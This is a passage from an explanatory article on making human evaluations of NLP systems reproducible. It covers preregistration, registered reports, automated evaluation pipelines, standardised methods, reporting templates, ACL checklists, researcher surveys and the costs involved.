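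Fixing the number of observations prevents optional stopping, in which researchers keep collecting data until they get the result they want. Suppose two systems are equally good and a team tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of ratings. If it stops at the first significant result, it will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time.

A common objection to preregistration is that researchers often get their best ideas from looking at the data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept this, and see no need to preregister exploratory work. They suggest testing such ideas on new data, or preregistering only the human evaluation. The human evaluation seems a good place to start, since the ratings do not exist until researchers collect them.

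Preregistration has other limits. A plan may leave gaps, and a dishonest researcher could register a study that has already finished. A team could also preregister a bad rule, such as dropping every rating more than one median absolute deviation from the median.

In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, so they could catch bad rules in it. The journal promises to publish the results if the team follows the plan, which removes the incentive to publish only large differences. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no NLP journal that offered registered reports. They found only four papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, that mentioned preregistration, and only two of those shared their own.

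Belz, Sedoc and colleagues (2024), in *Tutorial on Human Evaluation of NLP System Quality*, advise researchers to preregister after piloting the study and correcting the form and the code. They also recommend logging any unavoidable change after that, such as a bug fix, and reporting planned and unplanned analyses separately. The completed HEDS datasheet can form part of the preregistration.

### Automating the experiment

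A preregistered plan still relies on people to follow it. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, propose writing as much of the plan as possible in code. They divide an evaluation into steps that each turn one set of files into another:

| Step | Input | Output | What the team fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset selection | System inputs and outputs | Items to judge | How to sample the items and assign them to evaluators |
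| Presentation | Items | Ratings | The form, and instructions for any manual work |
| Response exclusion | Ratings | Valid ratings, and a list of work to repeat | The exclusion rule |
| Results processing | Valid ratings | Data ready to analyse | How to combine the ratings |
| Statistical analysis | Processed data | Results | Which tests to run, and under what conditions |

Presenting the task is the only step that has to involve people, and even then software can post it on a crowdsourcing site. If that is impractical, a researcher uploads a file or emails the forms, following written instructions that a good administrator could carry out without knowing the study's design. If a participant's ratings fail a check, the code prepares the same items for a replacement participant, until the set is complete. Researchers can explore the data afterwards if they label those analyses as exploratory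 and leave the original code unchanged.

Thomson and Belz demonstrate this with a planned study of grammaticality, in which 90 people would each rate 36 texts, giving 3,240 ratings of three systems. They tested the analysis code with invented ratings. When the ratings were random, the analysis correctly found no significant difference between systems. When the ratings varied around a different average for each system, the analysis found a clear difference, but agreement between evaluators (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.40, below the 0.67 the plan required for even tentative conclusions. A team that saw this result could reconsider its threshold before recruiting anyone.

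The trial also shows that automation can miss statistical problems. When every rating of a system was identical, the test statistic was 3,239, the highest possible value for 3,240 independent ratings. The test therefore treats ratings from the same person as independent, which makes false positives more likely. The invented ratings could not reveal this problem because they included no harsh evaluators or personal preferences. Adding these would make the trial more useful.

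Few authors release enough files for others to rerun their pipeline. Thomson and Belz checked 20 papers from the 2024 shared task, whose authors had all given ReproHum their evaluation items. Only four came with the full inputs, outputs and procedure for selecting items. Twelve included the ratings, but only four of those also included the script that processed them. For 13 papers, Thomson and Belz could not tell whether the authors had excluded any responses.

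### From item selection to results table

The imaginary fluency study could run as follows, if systems A and B had each summarised 40 articles:

1. A script draws four articles at random. It uses a recorded seed, so it will draw the same four whenever anyone runs it.
2. The script adds one summary with its words in random order, as an attention check, and shuffles the nine texts separately for each evaluator.
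3. A second script confirms that each system has four summaries, that none is blank and that the two systems' files differ.
4. The team enters invented ratings, with 4 for every summary by A and 3 for every summary by B, and checks that the results table shows those averages.
5. The team preregisters the plan and the scripts.
6. A researcher emails the form to three people. This is the only manual step.
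7. One person gives the scrambled summary a 4. The rule allows no more than 2, so the script drops all of that person's ratings and prepares a form for a replacement.
8. The script averages each evaluator's four ratings of each system and produces the table.

With the ratings from the original example, listed in the same order of evaluators each time, the table would be:

| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Mean |
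|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.00 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.00 |
| System B | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| A's lead | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Treating each evaluator's lead as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.74 to 1.74. Another lab could repeat every step exactly, but the study is far too small to show that A is better.

### Standard methods or tailored ones

Researchers could test an evaluation method once and then reuse it instead of designing a new one for each study. Several labs would run the same evaluation on the same outputs and publish how much their results differed. Later teams would use the same question, scale, form and analysis, with the same type and number of evaluators, and would know roughly how much variation to expect.

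Belz and colleagues think the lack of shared methods is probably a substantial cause of NLP's problems with human evaluation. They point out that the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones was already calling for a uniform evaluation framework in 1981. They define a method as including the quality criterion, the mode (such as rating or comparing) and the whole experimental design, so a standard would have to cover all of these, whereas QCET standardises only the criterion.

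The GENIE leaderboards came close to this approach, because the team tested how stable its setup was before using it for many systems. The two paraphrase studies in ReproHum's pool are also encouraging, since they used the same kind of comparison and all four repeats produced the same ranking as the original.

But reproducibility depends on the systems being compared as well as the method, and one of those studies included many easy comparisons. The same method might rank two good systems inconsistently, so labs would also have to test it on close comparisons.

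Mei and colleagues prefer evaluations tailored to each study's aims. They want researchers to consider earlier criteria, scales and procedures, then explain why they adopted or rejected them. Mei and colleagues found that only a quarter of the papers they read used earlier work to justify their criteria. Belz and colleagues also accept that purpose matters. In their example, "My dream breakfast" might be a good caption for a photo on social media but a poor description of what is on the table.

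A reasonable compromise would be to use a standard method for common criteria such as fluency and to require reasons for departing from it. Researchers gain little from adding to the fifteen existing meanings of "fluency", but a test of medical summaries may need its own questions and specialist evaluators. However, if a popular standard form had a fault, every study that used it would share the fault, and the agreement between their results would make them look more reliable than they were.

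### A minimum paragraph

Whichever method a team uses, it has to describe it. Mei and colleagues recommend a short paragraph as the minimum, and offer a seven-sentence description of their own study as a template. It covers the purpose, the number of items, the evaluators' backgrounds and training, their agreement and the analysis, and tells readers where to find the guidelines and screenshots. It does not mention payment or link to the items. A version for the fluency study that includes both might read:

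> Three master's students in linguistics, whom we recruited by email and paid £15 an hour, each rated eight news summaries for fluency from 1 to 5. They first read a guide and rated two practice summaries. We drew four articles at random and showed each person the summaries in a different random order. We excluded one further student who failed an attention check. A system's score is the mean of its 12 ratings. The summaries, form, guide, anonymous ratings and scripts are online.

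This takes up little space, and another lab could start work from the linked files.

### Conference checklists

ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist when they submit a paper. Five of the questions concern human participants. Authors state whether they have:

- reported the full instructions, including screenshots and warnings about risks;
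- reported how they recruited and paid people, and discussed whether the pay was adequate;
- discussed consent;
- obtained approval or an exemption from an ethics board;
- reported the evaluators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics.

For each "yes", authors cite the relevant section of the paper. They may answer "no" if they explain why, and a "no" is not grounds for rejection. However, editors can reject a submission without review if its authors systematically fail to cite sections or give reasons.

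None of these five questions covers the outputs that evaluators saw, the number of evaluators or the rule for excluding ratings. Authors could truthfully answer "yes" to all five and still leave another lab unable to repeat the study.

Mei and colleagues noted that reviewers rarely check the checklist answers, but that may be starting to change. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that the conferences now publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper. Readers can compare the answers with the paper, although nobody is required to do so.

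The evidence that checklists improve reporting is mixed. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to an earlier checklist from 2020. They found that after its introduction, authors reported more details about computational experiments, such as model settings and summary statistics. Submissions with more "yes" answers also had a higher acceptance rate. Better papers may simply include more details, but authors who know of this pattern could be tempted to answer "yes" too readily.

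For human annotation, *Who Annotates in NLP?* found no substantial immediate improvement after the current checklist arrived in 2022. Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021, rose slightly in 2022, and then improved more slowly than before. The growing number of model evaluations, which tend to report less, does not fully explain the slowdown, because reporting on new datasets levelled off too. But the analysis uses only eight yearly averages and has no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the checklist.

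### What researchers say and what they do

Thomson and colleagues ran the same survey on reproducibility in 2022 and 2024. Each time, 149 people answered, of whom 125 were NLP researchers and 24 worked mainly in other areas of machine learning. The 31 questions covered their experience of repeating their own and other people's work, the obstacles they met, what they shared and what would encourage them to do more.

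| Answer | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in my field should be easy to recreate | 93% | 97% |
| I'm happy with how my field addresses reproducibility | 17% | 9% |
| I always or frequently share full details of human evaluations | 61% | 66% |
| I always or frequently share data | 79% | 76% |
| I have recently tried to recreate a human evaluation (among those who had run one) | 27% | 33% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. With samples this small, a share near 60% would have to change by about 11 percentage points to reach significance.

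Thomson and colleagues then combined the questions into three broader measures: reproduction activity, practical steps that make work reproducible, and awareness. Two people who had not written the paper decided which answers counted as evidence for each. Activity and awareness rose significantly, but the increase in practical steps was not significant. If the tests treated several answers from one person as independent, they would have exaggerated the evidence for the increases in activity and awareness.

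The respondents were volunteers, and many worked on evaluation, so they probably cared more about reproducibility than most researchers. ReproHum let people who had answered in 2022 answer again, but the responses were anonymous, so nobody can tell how many did or whether anyone changed their mind.

Few papers make both their outputs and their form public, despite the 66% of respondents who say they usually share full details. Other answers are also more favourable than the published record:

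| Respondents in 2024 | Published work |
|---|---|
| 57% think others could easily recreate their work without contacting them | ReproHum had to send authors further questions about 26 of 28 experiments |
| 65 of the 108 who had run a human evaluation usually include one when they report automatic scores | 21 of 115 ACL papers with an evaluation included a human one |

The comparisons are rough because the survey counts people and the reviews count papers. The last row also compares researchers who run human evaluations with a sample of authors in general.

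### The costs

Of the 72 respondents who had run a human evaluation but never tried to recreate one, 37 chose lack of time as a reason, making it the most common. The need had not arisen for 36, and 29 cited a lack of funding.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues think preregistration adds little work, since ethics committees already require a similar description. Automation takes longer to set up, and Thomson and Belz accept that not every team has the time or skill to automate everything. Extra evaluators cost more than either, and going from three to 12 quadruples the wage bill if everyone rates the same items. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that teams developing models quickly may put speed ahead of thorough reporting, but want them to be open about it.

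Privacy limits what authors can release. Mechanical Turk worker IDs can identify people, so researchers must replace them before sharing ratings. Personal details can be harder to protect. *Who Annotates in NLP?* recommends reporting evaluators' age, gender and political orientation when the task concerns subjects such as hate speech, but warns against collecting sensitive information unnecessarily. If a study names the department where it recruited three students, their ages and genders might identify them.

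Companies may also have good business reasons for withholding a system's output. They could usually still publish the instructions, a blank form and the analysis code, which would let others examine the method, though not repeat the experiment.

Researchers also get little career benefit from reproductions. Of the 72 respondents who had not repeated a human evaluation, 23 said such work would be difficult to publish. Among all respondents, 64% said they would submit more reproductions if conferences reserved places for them, and 60% would apply for more funding if funders set money aside. Respondents may not do what they said they would, but a conference could test this by reserving a few places. Registered reports would also help, because a lab would know before paying its evaluators that a journal would publish the result, even if the original finding did not hold.
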